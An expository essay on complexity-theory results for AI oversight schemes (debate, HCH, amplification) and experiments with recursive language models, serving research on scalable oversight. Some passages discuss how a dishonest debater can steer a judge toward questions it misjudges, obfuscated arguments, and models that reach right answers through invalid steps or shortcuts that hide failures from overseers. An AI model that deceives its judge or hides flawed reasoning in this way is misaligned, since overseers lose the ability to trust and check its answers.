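1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate, which takes log₂ s bits.
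3. The judge reads Bob's bits, then reads the value of that gate and its two inputs.
4. Alice loses if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if Bob named the output gate and its value is no. Otherwise she wins.

If the answer is yes, Alice writes the true values and Bob has no error to point out. If the answer is no and Alice writes no for the output gate, Bob names that gate. If she writes yes there instead, at least one of her values is false. Bob goes through the circuit from the inputs and names the first gate with a false value. That gate's inputs are correct, so the judge sees that its value doesn't follow from them.

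For a circuit with a million gates, 20 bits are enough to name any gate, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The judge reads those 20 bits and three of Alice's million bits, 23 in total.

The same method extends to PSPACE, where the function may have no circuit of reasonable size. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate of polynomial length. Alice then writes out the gates of the circuit that the judge would have used to decide the winner, and Bob names one gate. That circuit has polynomial size, so the judge reads only O(log n) bits.

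The converse is also true. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions. For ℓ proportional to log n, this number is polynomial in n.

The debaters can skip every round the judge could never read. A polynomial-size table can then list what the judge reads next after each possible reply.

Such a table may differ for each input length n and may be impossible to compute efficiently. Complexity theorists write "/poly" for a class whose machines receive polynomially long advice that depends only on n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove that O(log n) bits are enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly.

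The judge can't do much better than this. If a function depends on all n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes at least log₂ n queries. To decide whether a million bits are all 1, the judge needs at least 20 queries, and the circuit bound shows that 23 are enough. Letting the judge choose positions at random lowers the minimum by at most three queries.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that an input of a million bits needs about 20 queries, however complex the problem is. The bound their theorem guarantees is higher but still very small. It is 43 queries if the circuit that checks the debate has n² gates, where n is the input length, and 63 if it has n³.

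### What the count of bits leaves out

The table compares the costs, ignoring constant factors. T is the number of human steps in the full computation.

| Scheme | Human or judge | Honest AI's computing | Dishonest AI's computing | Length of exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully evaluated HCH tree | T judgements | T steps | No more than honesty would take | T entries |
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed answers | One judgement | T log T steps | Unlimited | T entries |
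| Doubly-efficient debate, varying answers | K² judgements | K² · T log T steps | Unlimited | T entries |
| Prover-estimator debate | One judgement per debate, over about ρᵈ debates | Alice must know every subclaim; Bob may need many calls to her strategy | Limited for Alice, unlimited for Bob | d rounds |
| Debate query complexity, for PSPACE/poly | log n bits | Unlimited | Unlimited | Not counted |

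Debate query complexity does not limit the length of the transcript. In the million-gate example, Alice writes a million bits so that the judge can read three of them. If the judge reads ℓ bits, the debate never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds, but for ℓ = 23 that bound is still more than eight million.

The circuit bound also assumes that everyone knows the circuit's gates, but a person's judgement has no gates. One could treat the judgement as a single large gate, but the judge would then have to read everything the person needs to see. If the person needs 1,000 bits to answer a question, the judge must read 1,021 bits to check that gate in a million-gate circuit, instead of 23. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how human judgements affect the number of bits the judge must read in general.

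Finally, the measure assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. This assumption hardly matters for a million-gate circuit, because Bob can run the circuit himself and find the false gate. But for a PSPACE problem, playing the preceding debate perfectly may take exponential time. If Bob has less power than that, he may know that Alice is wrong without knowing which 20 bits to write.

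## What the theorems assume and whether real overseers meet it

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, among other idealisations. The theorems about HCH also assume a tireless human, a perfectly trained M and a tree in which no copy makes a mistake, and they describe problems of unlimited size. No real overseer meets these conditions exactly, but some matter much less than others.

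### A person who can follow any polynomial-time procedure

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* assumes that H can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing beyond. As a description of a person, this is wrong in both directions. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who created the *Alignment Newsletter*, made this point in the comments under Hubinger's post. He can work out whether a logical formula with fewer than ten clauses can be made true, although the general problem is NP-complete. But he can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. (At one multiplication per second, it would take more than 31,000 years.)

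Another commenter noted that a problem can be in P without anyone knowing an algorithm for it. A program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, but for more than three centuries nobody could have written it. Similarly, H may "have a strategy" that nobody has found. Irving describes the human in these results as a "(choosable) polynomial time algorithm" in *All of Geoffrey Irving's Comments + Replies*, but the theorems don't help the designer choose it.

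The proofs require very little of H, though. In the TQBF strategy, a copy substitutes a value and combines two replies. In the linked-list strategy, it looks up one of perhaps 160 cases. A careful person could do either, as long as the messages were short enough to read. So the theorems only need to assume that H can reliably carry out a small fixed step, which is much more plausible than assuming that H can solve everything in P.

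Finding the strategy is harder. The rules of chess more or less supply it, but nobody has written down a set of sub-questions guaranteed to give the right answer to "Is this drug safe enough to approve?"

The same commenter gave an example of a benefit that complexity classes don't capture. Suppose nobody has a good algorithm for estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine design, and a general AI system invents one and runs it. The problem was already in P, so the AI has added nothing in terms of complexity classes. Yet finding algorithms is a large part of what people would want from a very capable system.

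### Whether a physical M could be optimal

The theorems are about an M with the lowest possible loss. A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that nobody could ever build one:

1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At their optimum, HCH, debate, market making and recursive reward modeling would solve problems outside P.
3. So nobody can build a machine that behaves as these proposals would at their optimum.
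4. The existing arguments for the safety of these proposals are about their optimum.
5. So the existing arguments would not show that a machine trained in one of these ways is safe.

For debate, step 2 assumes that PSPACE is larger than P, but for weak HCH with unlimited depth it needs no unproved assumption.

Most replies were about step 1. One reader pointed out that the commenter was writing on a device that can solve any computable problem, given enough time and memory. The commenter answered that "can" meant "can in practice", and that a laptop is, strictly speaking, only a finite state machine.

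Shah had a different objection. He read P as a stand-in for whatever the human can do, which turns step 1 into the much less believable claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems H cannot solve. If P is meant literally and humans can solve everything in P, step 1 still implies that no machine can solve a problem that humans can't. Anyone who finds that absurd has to reject either step 1 or the assumption that humans can solve everything in P. The commenter had taken the post literally but would not make that assumption, and thought that AI could offer at most a polynomial speedup over humans.

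Step 1 is badly worded, but step 3 is true for a simpler reason. An optimal M must match H on every finite string, and no finite machine can read them all. This also applies to multiplication, yet people trust calculators within their range. A more useful test is whether M can match H on every question in the tree below the question somebody actually asks.

By that test, the size of the formula matters. The earlier timings for TQBF showed that brute force is enough for a formula with 30 variables, so M can be exactly right there. Brute force is hopeless for 100 variables, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every such formula. The commenter's argument therefore applies to questions too large for brute force, which are the ones that would justify using HCH. Some large questions may have extra structure that makes them easier, but we can't learn how from a theorem about the whole class.

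The theorem also gives no guarantee for an M that only comes close to the optimum, however small its loss. Suppose M misjudges whether a single number is prime in the tree that counts the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, but does every addition correctly. It then disagrees with H on one question out of about 2.5 × 10³⁰, so if training weighted those questions equally, its loss would be almost exactly the minimum. But its answer to the first question would still be wrong by one.

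Hubinger accepted most of the argument. He agreed that conclusions about the optimum may not carry over to real models, but didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the proposals. He thought it meant researchers need to find guarantees that hold away from the optimum. Shah also granted that trained models won't be exactly optimal, but thought it useful to know what would happen if they were. He compared the theorems to proofs that a reinforcement learning algorithm converges to the best policy given unlimited data, computing power and model capacity. He trusts a practical algorithm more if engineers adapted it from one with such a proof.

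The comparison makes the HCH theorems look slightly stronger than they are. A convergence proof shows that, under ideal conditions, training reaches the optimum. Hubinger's proofs assume an M that is already at the optimum and show that its answers are right, so they would hold even if no training process ever came close to producing such an M.

The commenter was right that, in 2020, the theorems gave no reason to trust a system that fell short of the optimum. Later work on debate has done some of what Hubinger asked for. Doubly-efficient debate limits how much work the honest debater must do, and prover-estimator debate deals with flaws that neither side can locate. Both still assume that training finds good strategies within those limits, and neither changes the HCH theorems, which require M to satisfy its equation exactly.

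### Growth rates and tasks of fixed size

Every real task has a fixed size, and any problem with a fixed maximum size is in P, because a program could store all the answers in a table. Ordinary 8 × 8 chess is in P for this reason, even though no one could build the table. If "this scheme reaches PSPACE" described only what happens as inputs grow without limit, we could learn nothing from it about any real task.

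Even the comparison between polynomial and exponential time can mislead at small sizes. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is faster than one that takes n¹⁰ steps for every n from 2 to 58, and slower from 59 on. The commenter who raised this kind of worry also gave the usual reply that the constants in everyday algorithms tend to be reasonable, so an algorithm's complexity class is normally a good guide at the sizes people care about.

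A better reply for HCH is that the proofs contain more information than the class names. The TQBF strategy needs one level of consultation per variable, two questions per copy, and messages about as long as the formula. These requirements apply to a formula with 12 variables as well as in the limit. A designer can therefore ask how many levels, copies and symbols a particular task needs, whatever its complexity class.

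For a human H, this way of counting also shows gains that the complexity class doesn't. A binary tree of copies with 40 levels could multiply the trillion numbers that Shah couldn't, with one multiplication per copy. The numbers near the top would be far too long for a person to read, so the copies would need pointers and would have to split up the long multiplications too. HCH would then be doing something no person could, though this wouldn't move it to a larger class, because multiplication is already in P.

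### One wrong answer in a hundred

The induction behind the HCH theorems needs every copy to answer correctly. Suppose instead that a binary tree has depth 10, and that each of the 1,024 copies at the bottom independently gives a wrong answer 1% of the time. The chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.00003,

or about one in 30,000. On average, ten of them are wrong. If the copies higher up make mistakes at the same rate, the chance that all 2,047 copies are right is about one in a billion.

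The top copy can sometimes be right even when some answers below it are wrong. How much an error matters depends on how the tree combines the answers. In the table, only the bottom copies make mistakes.

| What the tree works out from 1,024 judgements | Chance that the top answer is right |
|---|---|
| Whether every passage in a contract is acceptable, when they all are | 0.00003 |
| Exactly how many whole numbers below 1,024 are prime | About 0.01 |
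| Whether a formula with ten alternating quantifiers is true | At least 0.72 |
| Whether more than half of a set of studies support a claim, when 60% do | More than 0.999999 |

One false alarm is enough to reject the contract. The count of primes is right only if the number of composites that copies mistake for primes equals the number of primes they miss. The range contains 172 primes, but the tree would report about 179 on average.

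The top answer for the quantified formula is right surprisingly often. If the formula is true, the "there exists" player has a winning strategy that involves only 32 of the 1,024 bottom copies. Both branches must succeed at five of the ten quantifiers, the "for all" ones, which gives 2⁵ = 32 copies, and one good branch is enough at the other five. If those 32 copies are right, mistakes in the other bottom copies can't change the top answer to no. The chance that all 32 are right is 0.99³², or about 72%, so the top answer is right at least that often. The same reasoning applies to a false formula, with the two players exchanged. For some formulas, the chance of a right answer is hardly any higher than 72%.

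Debate can do better on the same formula because its judge evaluates only one of the 1,024 endings. If nobody can predict the judge's mistakes, the debater with the right answer steers to a winning ending. The debate then gives the right answer 99% of the time, because the judge has a 1% chance of misjudging that ending. If both debaters know in advance which endings the judge will misjudge, they play for the endings that the judge will count as wins, and the debate gives the same result as an HCH tree combining the same 1,024 judgements, mistakes included.

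### Errors that every copy shares

H can guard against wrong answers from M by asking each question several times and taking the majority answer. A deterministic M would give the same answer to the same question every time, so either M must sample its answers at random or H must label the attempts to make each question slightly different.

If the errors are independent, a majority of five attempts is wrong about once in 100,000 times, so repetition raises the chance that all 1,024 bottom answers are right from 0.003% to 99%. Even with 2¹⁰⁰ bottom questions, 47 attempts at each are enough to keep the chance of any wrong majority below 1%. The number of attempts needed per question grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the tree, so H still runs in polynomial time.

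The total computation can grow much faster. If H repeats questions five times at every level, not just at the bottom, each copy in the depth-10 tree asks ten questions instead of two, and the number of copies at the bottom rises from 1,024 to ten billion.

But independence is hard to justify here. Copies of one person have the same knowledge gaps, habits and instructions. If one misreads a legal term, the others probably will too. In a trained system, a single model answers all the questions, so its mistakes are likely to be correlated as well.

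Suppose the 1% error rate is made up of 0.9% random slips and 0.1% questions that every copy gets wrong. Repetition can remove nearly all the slips, but not the errors that every copy makes, so the chance that all 1,024 bottom questions are answered correctly is at most 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 36%. Repetition also makes these errors harder to notice, because the attempts agree, which looks like evidence that the answer is right.

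Shared errors can also be frequent or affect every copy at once. If there is a 1% chance that every copy misunderstands the whole task, then all the answers are right 99% of the time and may all be wrong the rest of the time. The tree looks more reliable than it would if errors were independent, but when every copy makes the same mistake, there is no correct majority to outvote it.

Using several people instead of copies of one would help with individual blind spots, although people with the same training often share misconceptions. H could also split a question in two unrelated ways and compare the results. That might expose an error caused by how one version framed the question, but it would not help if H lacked a fact that both versions needed.

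A tree can tolerate shared errors if its computation is robust in the sense that Chen and colleagues use. In the studies example, any 101 of the 614 favourable judgements could be wrong without changing the result, whether or not the errors are independent. But for some quantified formulas, a single wrong ending reverses the answer. So a designer who worries about systematic error should focus more on how the tree splits the question than on how many copies answer each part.

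An overseer's accuracy also depends on who chooses the questions. In HCH, H's instructions determine the questions, so a type that the person misjudges may rarely come up. In debate, a dishonest debater has a strong incentive to look for such questions. A judge who is right about 99.9% of ordinary questions may be right much less often about questions that an opponent has selected. The honest debater can try to steer the debate elsewhere, but makes only half of the moves.

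### Turing machines and ordinary reasoning

Even if every copy were reliable, a proof about simulating Turing machines might have nothing to do with how people would use HCH. Shah sees these proofs as analogies for how a scheme is supposed to outperform a human. He found Hubinger's Turing-machine simulations less compelling than the original proof for debate. That proof involves finding a winning path in a two-player game, which he called the typical structure of a PSPACE-complete problem, and is closer to how debate should work in practice.

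Hubinger also described his proofs as something like analogies that give a sense of how powerful the proposals are in theory. He writes in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* that he is not a complexity theorist and was not confident in his understanding of the standard hardest problems for PSPACE and EXP, so he "just did everything with Turing machines instead".

That suggests that some of Shah's complaint is about the proof rather than HCH. The TQBF tree proves the PSPACE result without a Turing machine. Its copies ask whether there is a choice that works whatever happens next. People reason this way about negotiations and military plans. The copies in the chess tree reason the same way.

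But looking ahead through possible moves is only one kind of reasoning. Someone judging whether a historical explanation is convincing, or whether an experiment supports its conclusion, doesn't have a list of legal moves or an obvious final position to evaluate. The theorems can't show that such questions split into parts that a person can judge separately, so Shah's point still applies to these questions. The debate proof at least describes a process that people might actually follow, in which one person makes a claim and another attacks its weakest part.

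A resemblance of this kind justifies investigating debate but doesn't prove that it works. When human debaters tried the process on physics puzzles, they ran into obfuscated arguments, which the original proof had excluded by giving both sides unlimited computing power. The analogy failed at its assumption that an opponent can always find the flaw. The proof looked natural partly because people tend to take that assumption for granted.

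### What follows from membership of a large class

Like Irving and colleagues' result for debate, the theorems for HCH rule out the objection that the form of the supervision would severely limit what even a perfect M could do, so any failure must have another cause.

A scheme in EXP is not automatically a better choice than one in PSPACE. Reaching a larger class makes a scheme's ideal result more powerful, but it also puts that result further beyond anything a physical machine could match on large questions. If training gets equally far with both schemes, the difference between their ideals may never matter. The commenter who argued about physical machines asked whether this makes a large class bad news. It doesn't by itself, because a training method can be useful while falling well short of its ideal.

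The theorems also don't establish that training would find a good M. They don't address how many examples a learner needs or whether it would get stuck with a worse solution, such as the M that misjudges a single number in the prime count.

The theorems do not establish that a trained system is safe. Irving places the correspondence between training schemes and complexity classes within outer alignment, which concerns whether the training signal rewards the right behaviour. A system might score well on that signal and still behave differently after training, on questions that training never covered. An exactly optimal M cannot do this, because the equation fixes its answers wherever H's strategy settles them. A real M has seen only a tiny sample of the questions, and the theorems do not restrict its answers to the rest.

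The theorems don't show that the schemes are practical to run either, since a strategy that needs 2¹⁰⁰ copies counts as a success. Someone deciding whether to use HCH would have to work out separately how much computation it needs.

When OpenAI's alignment team recruited the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in 2022, debate was the direction that excited the team most. They wanted to know whether IP = PSPACE, MIP = NEXP or the PCP theorem could help a weak but trustworthy verifier oversee a stronger system. (The PCP theorem shows how to rewrite a certificate so that reading a few random bits of it exposes a false claim with good probability.) Aaronson is cautious, and says only that debate is one of the places where complexity theory might contribute to alignment. One reason for caution is that the proofs of IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP break down when part of the problem is a person's judgement,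 which is the obstacle behind Irving's heuristic.

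## Experiments with models that call copies of themselves

The theorems assume a perfect M, so only experiments can show how close training gets to one. Christiano and colleagues ran such experiments in the 2018 paper that proposed iterated amplification, using hand-written rules in place of the person. More recent experiments let language models call copies of themselves.

### Amplification on five puzzles

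The 2018 experiments trained a neural network X on five kinds of puzzle. Besides finding distances in a network, X had to:

- apply a shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times and say where a given item ends up,
- work out the value of a variable defined through a list of 64 assignments,
- add up a function over all six-digit binary inputs that match a pattern,
- find the label attached to the tree that contains a given point.

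In the shuffle puzzle, the rules split a question about where an item lands after 2k shuffles into two questions for X. The first is where the item lands after k shuffles, and the second is where an item in that position lands after k more. Halving five times reduces 63 shuffles to one. The rules could also look up basic facts, such as the effect of a single shuffle, and always got the right answer.

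A second network learned to imitate the rules, so the rules were needed for only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per puzzle. X then learned to predict the answers that this second network reached with X's help, without being given the correct answers. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned all five puzzles almost as quickly but needed about twice as much computation per question.

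Some accuracy was lost at each level. X was always slightly less accurate than the combination it was imitating, and on the shuffle puzzle that combination was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than X was on questions one level shallower. The loss was tolerable over five levels, but that is little evidence that it would be tolerable in a tree with a hundred.

The rules for distances are unusual because their chains of calls may never end. To find the first step on the shortest path from x to y, the rules call X on the same question. They may then compare X's answer with a random neighbour of x and keep whichever seems closer to y. Training still worked because each round could replace X's current guess with a better one.

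An ordinary program can solve all five puzzles in polynomial time, so the results measure capability and don't test whether consultations take a system beyond P. They also show that X can learn correct answers from a decomposition alone, which matters for oversight. However, the rules never produced an error, and nothing in the set-up rewarded X for giving misleading answers.

### A prompt kept behind a reference

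Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system that comes closer to strong HCH. It works with existing language models and handles prompts far longer than their context windows:

1. The system stores the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session.
2. The model at the top sees only the prompt's length, its first few words and instructions for reaching the rest.
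3. The model writes code that searches the prompt, cuts out pieces and calls a model on them, in a loop if necessary.
4. The session runs the code and keeps the results in variables. The model sees only the beginning of anything the code prints.
5. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, which may itself be the contents of a variable.

The variable's name acts as a pointer, so the model can pass on millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) without reading them and return an answer longer than its own context window.

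These experiments differ from strong HCH in important ways. With a recursion depth of 1, the top-level model has pointers, but it calls plain models that receive only ordinary messages and must fit their whole piece of text into their context. The called models get their own Python sessions only at depth 2 or more.

The other difference is that the system uses Python, which can carry out any computation without calling a model, given enough time and memory. The system's scores therefore can't confirm or refute the results about depth and complexity classes. Model calls matter for steps that nobody can write code for, such as deciding what kind of thing a question is asking about.

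Zhang and colleagues tested this on four tasks. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about large collections of program files. BrowseComp+ has research questions whose answers are spread over 1,000 documents, which total 6 to 11 million tokens. OOLONG requires a judgement about nearly every line of a text, and OOLONG-Pairs about nearly every pair of entries. The table gives scores out of 100. Depth 0 means that the model has the Python session but can't call other models.

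| Model and depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
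| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Nearly all of GPT-5's gain on BrowseComp+ comes from having access to the text by reference. An ordinary coding agent that kept the documents in a file did even better, scoring 94.0, but it scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs. Calls help GPT-5 most when the answer depends on many small judgements. OOLONG-Pairs is the only task on which each extra level of calls clearly helped, but it has just 20 questions.

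Qwen3-Coder often did worse as the calls were nested more deeply. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to syntax errors in its code, which affect more of the call tree when the called models also write code. In the GPT-5 experiments, the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the calls, so those trees were not made up of copies of one model.

GPT-5's average cost at depths 0 to 3 ranged from $0.11 to $1.10 per question. The median run cost less than giving GPT-5 the prompt directly, but a few runs in which it had trouble finding an answer raised the average.

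A further test used GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts. With calls at depth 1, the overall score rose from 38.7 to 50.6, but the mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. When the prompt also explained how to split up the problems, the overall score reached 65.6 and the mathematics score 32.0. Those explanations play the same role as H's instructions in the theorems.

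### Does another level help?

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the tests with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. In one test, the models had to find a single phrase hidden in a long text. Both always found it on their own, but DeepSeek's score fell to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, and its average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 and then 344.5. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2.

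DeepSeek seemed to benefit on OOLONG, scoring 0% alone, 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2. But Wang found that DeepSeek had reached the right answers on its own and lost the marks because it wrapped them in long explanations, so part of the apparent gain comes from formatting. Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so the drop from 42.1% to 33.7% amounts to less than two questions, but the 30-point fall in the search for a phrase is harder to dismiss.

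Some of the failures were strange. When asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in a text, DeepSeek at depth 2 listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. (As printed, the question was about magic numbers "for unknown", which probably made the error more likely.) Kimi K2 sometimes returned code that would print its answer instead of the answer itself. In another run, DeepSeek spent over 12 minutes rechecking results it already had.

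Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2026) reached a similar conclusion about recursion in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*. They reran the system of Zhang and colleagues with calls at depth 1 and with no calls. GPT-5 did better without calls on CodeQA (65.2 against 59.5) and BrowseComp+ (89.7 against 86.0), and slightly worse on OOLONG (50.5 against 53.0). Qwen3-Coder did better with calls on all three, including CodeQA, where Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite. CodeQA and this version of OOLONG have 50 questions each, so a score near 60 has a standard error of about seven points, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

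Alizadeh and colleagues gained more by running the same question eight times. Their system keeps the attempts that agree on the most common answer, then picks one based on its length and the model's stated confidence. It scored up to 22 points higher than the original system. They conclude that recursion is not the main source of the original system's performance, and that seems right for these three tasks. But they didn't test OOLONG-Pairs, where depth had helped most.

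All of these studies measure capability by comparing final answers with an answer key. An overseer has no answer key, and eight attempts by one model may all make the same mistake.

### What fits in the context

Other researchers have studied what a language model can compute through its own text, without a Python session. A model that reasons step by step normally keeps everything it has written in its context. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) lets the model mark where a sub-task begins and where its answer is. A fixed rule then deletes the intermediate steps and keeps the answer.

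The PENCIL paper proves that if a Turing machine takes T steps and uses S memory cells, some fixed model using PENCIL can simulate it by writing O(T) tokens with a context of length O(S). The model writes out the machine's steps until its text is more than twice as long as a description of the machine's current configuration. It then writes that description, and PENCIL's deletion rule removes everything before it. Waiting this long keeps the total length of the descriptions in proportion to the length of the steps. With a context of polynomial length, PENCIL can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE.

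In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, whose EXP result appeared earlier, Yang and colleagues prove that no method of managing a single context can take a model beyond PSPACE. To go further, a model has to open separate contexts and nest them deeply.

PENCIL keeps every unfinished task in the context while it works on a sub-task, so its context must hold a whole path through the HCH tree, like the memory of the machine in the depth-first walk. A recursive model keeps unfinished tasks outside the context, so only one task has to fit.

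| Model with a context of polynomial length | What the context must hold | Problems it can solve | HCH counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes nothing | All the working so far | P | One copy of H |
| Deletes finished working, as in PENCIL | Every unfinished task | PSPACE | Tree of polynomial depth |
| Opens a new context for each sub-task, to any depth | One task | EXP | Tree of unlimited depth with a message cap |

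So for recursive models, context length corresponds to the message cap, and call depth corresponds to the depth of the tree, except that callers that only pass on a reply are treated specially. These theorems, too, leave open whether training would find such models.

Recursion also doesn't help a model read a long input. Yang and colleagues point out that if a fact is hidden somewhere in a million tokens, some call must still have that part of the text in its context. The Python variable in Zhang and colleagues' system gives the model a way to reach text that nobody has put in the message.

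### Small models trained to follow the tree

The PENCIL experiments include TQBF, also called QBF. A model with 10.6 million parameters learned from worked examples of the same recursive procedure that H follows. It answered all 100 test formulas correctly at every size up to ten variables, and its written steps matched the procedure exactly. A model trained on the same steps without deletion got only about 70% right on formulas with eight or more variables.

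With ten variables, deletion cut the longest text from 151,661 tokens to 649. The HCH tree for such a formula has 2,047 copies, 11 of them on its longest path, so the longest text had about 74 tokens per copy in the tree without deletion and 59 per copy on the path with it. The depth-first walk therefore behaves in a trained model much as expected from the theory, at least for formulas small enough for a laptop to solve immediately.

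Yang and colleagues trained recursive models on two other problems. For the first, they taught a model with 3 billion parameters to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, by trying values and backtracking. It scored 98% on easy problems, 95% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. It had not been trained on any hard problems. GPT-4o scored 48.8% on the hard set, but it was only given a prompt, while the recursive model had been trained on worked solutions. A system that had fully learned the procedure would have scored close to 100%.

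The second problem was Go on a 4 × 4 board. Go was a natural choice because it is EXP-complete when generalized to boards of any size, although a program can solve the 4 × 4 game completely. A model with 3.2 million parameters learned to reproduce such a program's search. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced the whole search 38.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for PENCIL and 1.0% for a model that deleted nothing. On the ordinary test positions, the recursive model needed at most 54 tokens of context, while the model without deletion needed up to 16,356.

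Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, offer an explanation for gaps like this. A model that sees all the earlier working can learn a shortcut, such as copying a value from an inner step that happens to equal the final answer throughout training. The shortcut does no harm on problems like those in training, where the model catches up with a recursive one given enough data, but the model fails on longer problems. They prove that a model can be perfect on complete pieces of working and still fail when given one of the sub-problems alone.

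In HCH, the answer M(q) depends only on the question q. Giving each sub-task a separate context enforces this, because the model can't see where the question came from. The experiments measure accuracy, but the result also matters for trust, because an overseer who tests a model only on complete solutions might never discover that it can't do the sub-tasks.

### Right answers from invalid steps

Only the Go experiment among these studies checked whether the written steps justified the answer. All three models nearly always named the right winner on ordinary test positions. Yang and colleagues then counted an answer only if every proposed move was legal, every sub-result was correct and the conclusion followed from them.

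| Model | Right winner | Right winner with a valid search |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes nothing | 96.9% | 81.6% |
| PENCIL | 96.5% | 90.6% |
| Recursive | 99.2% | 96.9% |

About 15% of the time, the model that deleted nothing gave a correct answer without having shown that it was correct. This measures trustworthiness in a limited sense. It relies on a program that gives the true value of every position, and nobody has such a program for the questions that need oversight.

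Without such a program, a tree's sub-results are hard to grade. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes how to train a model by reinforcement learning to decide when to delegate, what to ask its copies and how to combine their work. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a final result may be easy to verify while the sub-tasks a model invents have no known answers. They train the model to write its own marking criteria for these sub-tasks. This raised average scores by 5.4 points over strong recursive systems in one text-based environment and by 13.1 in another. These are gains in capability, but the same network does the work and marks it, so it will pass any mistake it can't recognise.

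*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) replaces the code that models write for themselves with a small set of operations, verified in advance, for splitting a text, working on the parts and combining the results. The number of calls is fixed before the run starts, so the model can't recheck endlessly, and an overseer can inspect how the tree divides the task. The model still answers the questions at the bottom of the tree, and the operations combine its answers whether or not they are correct.
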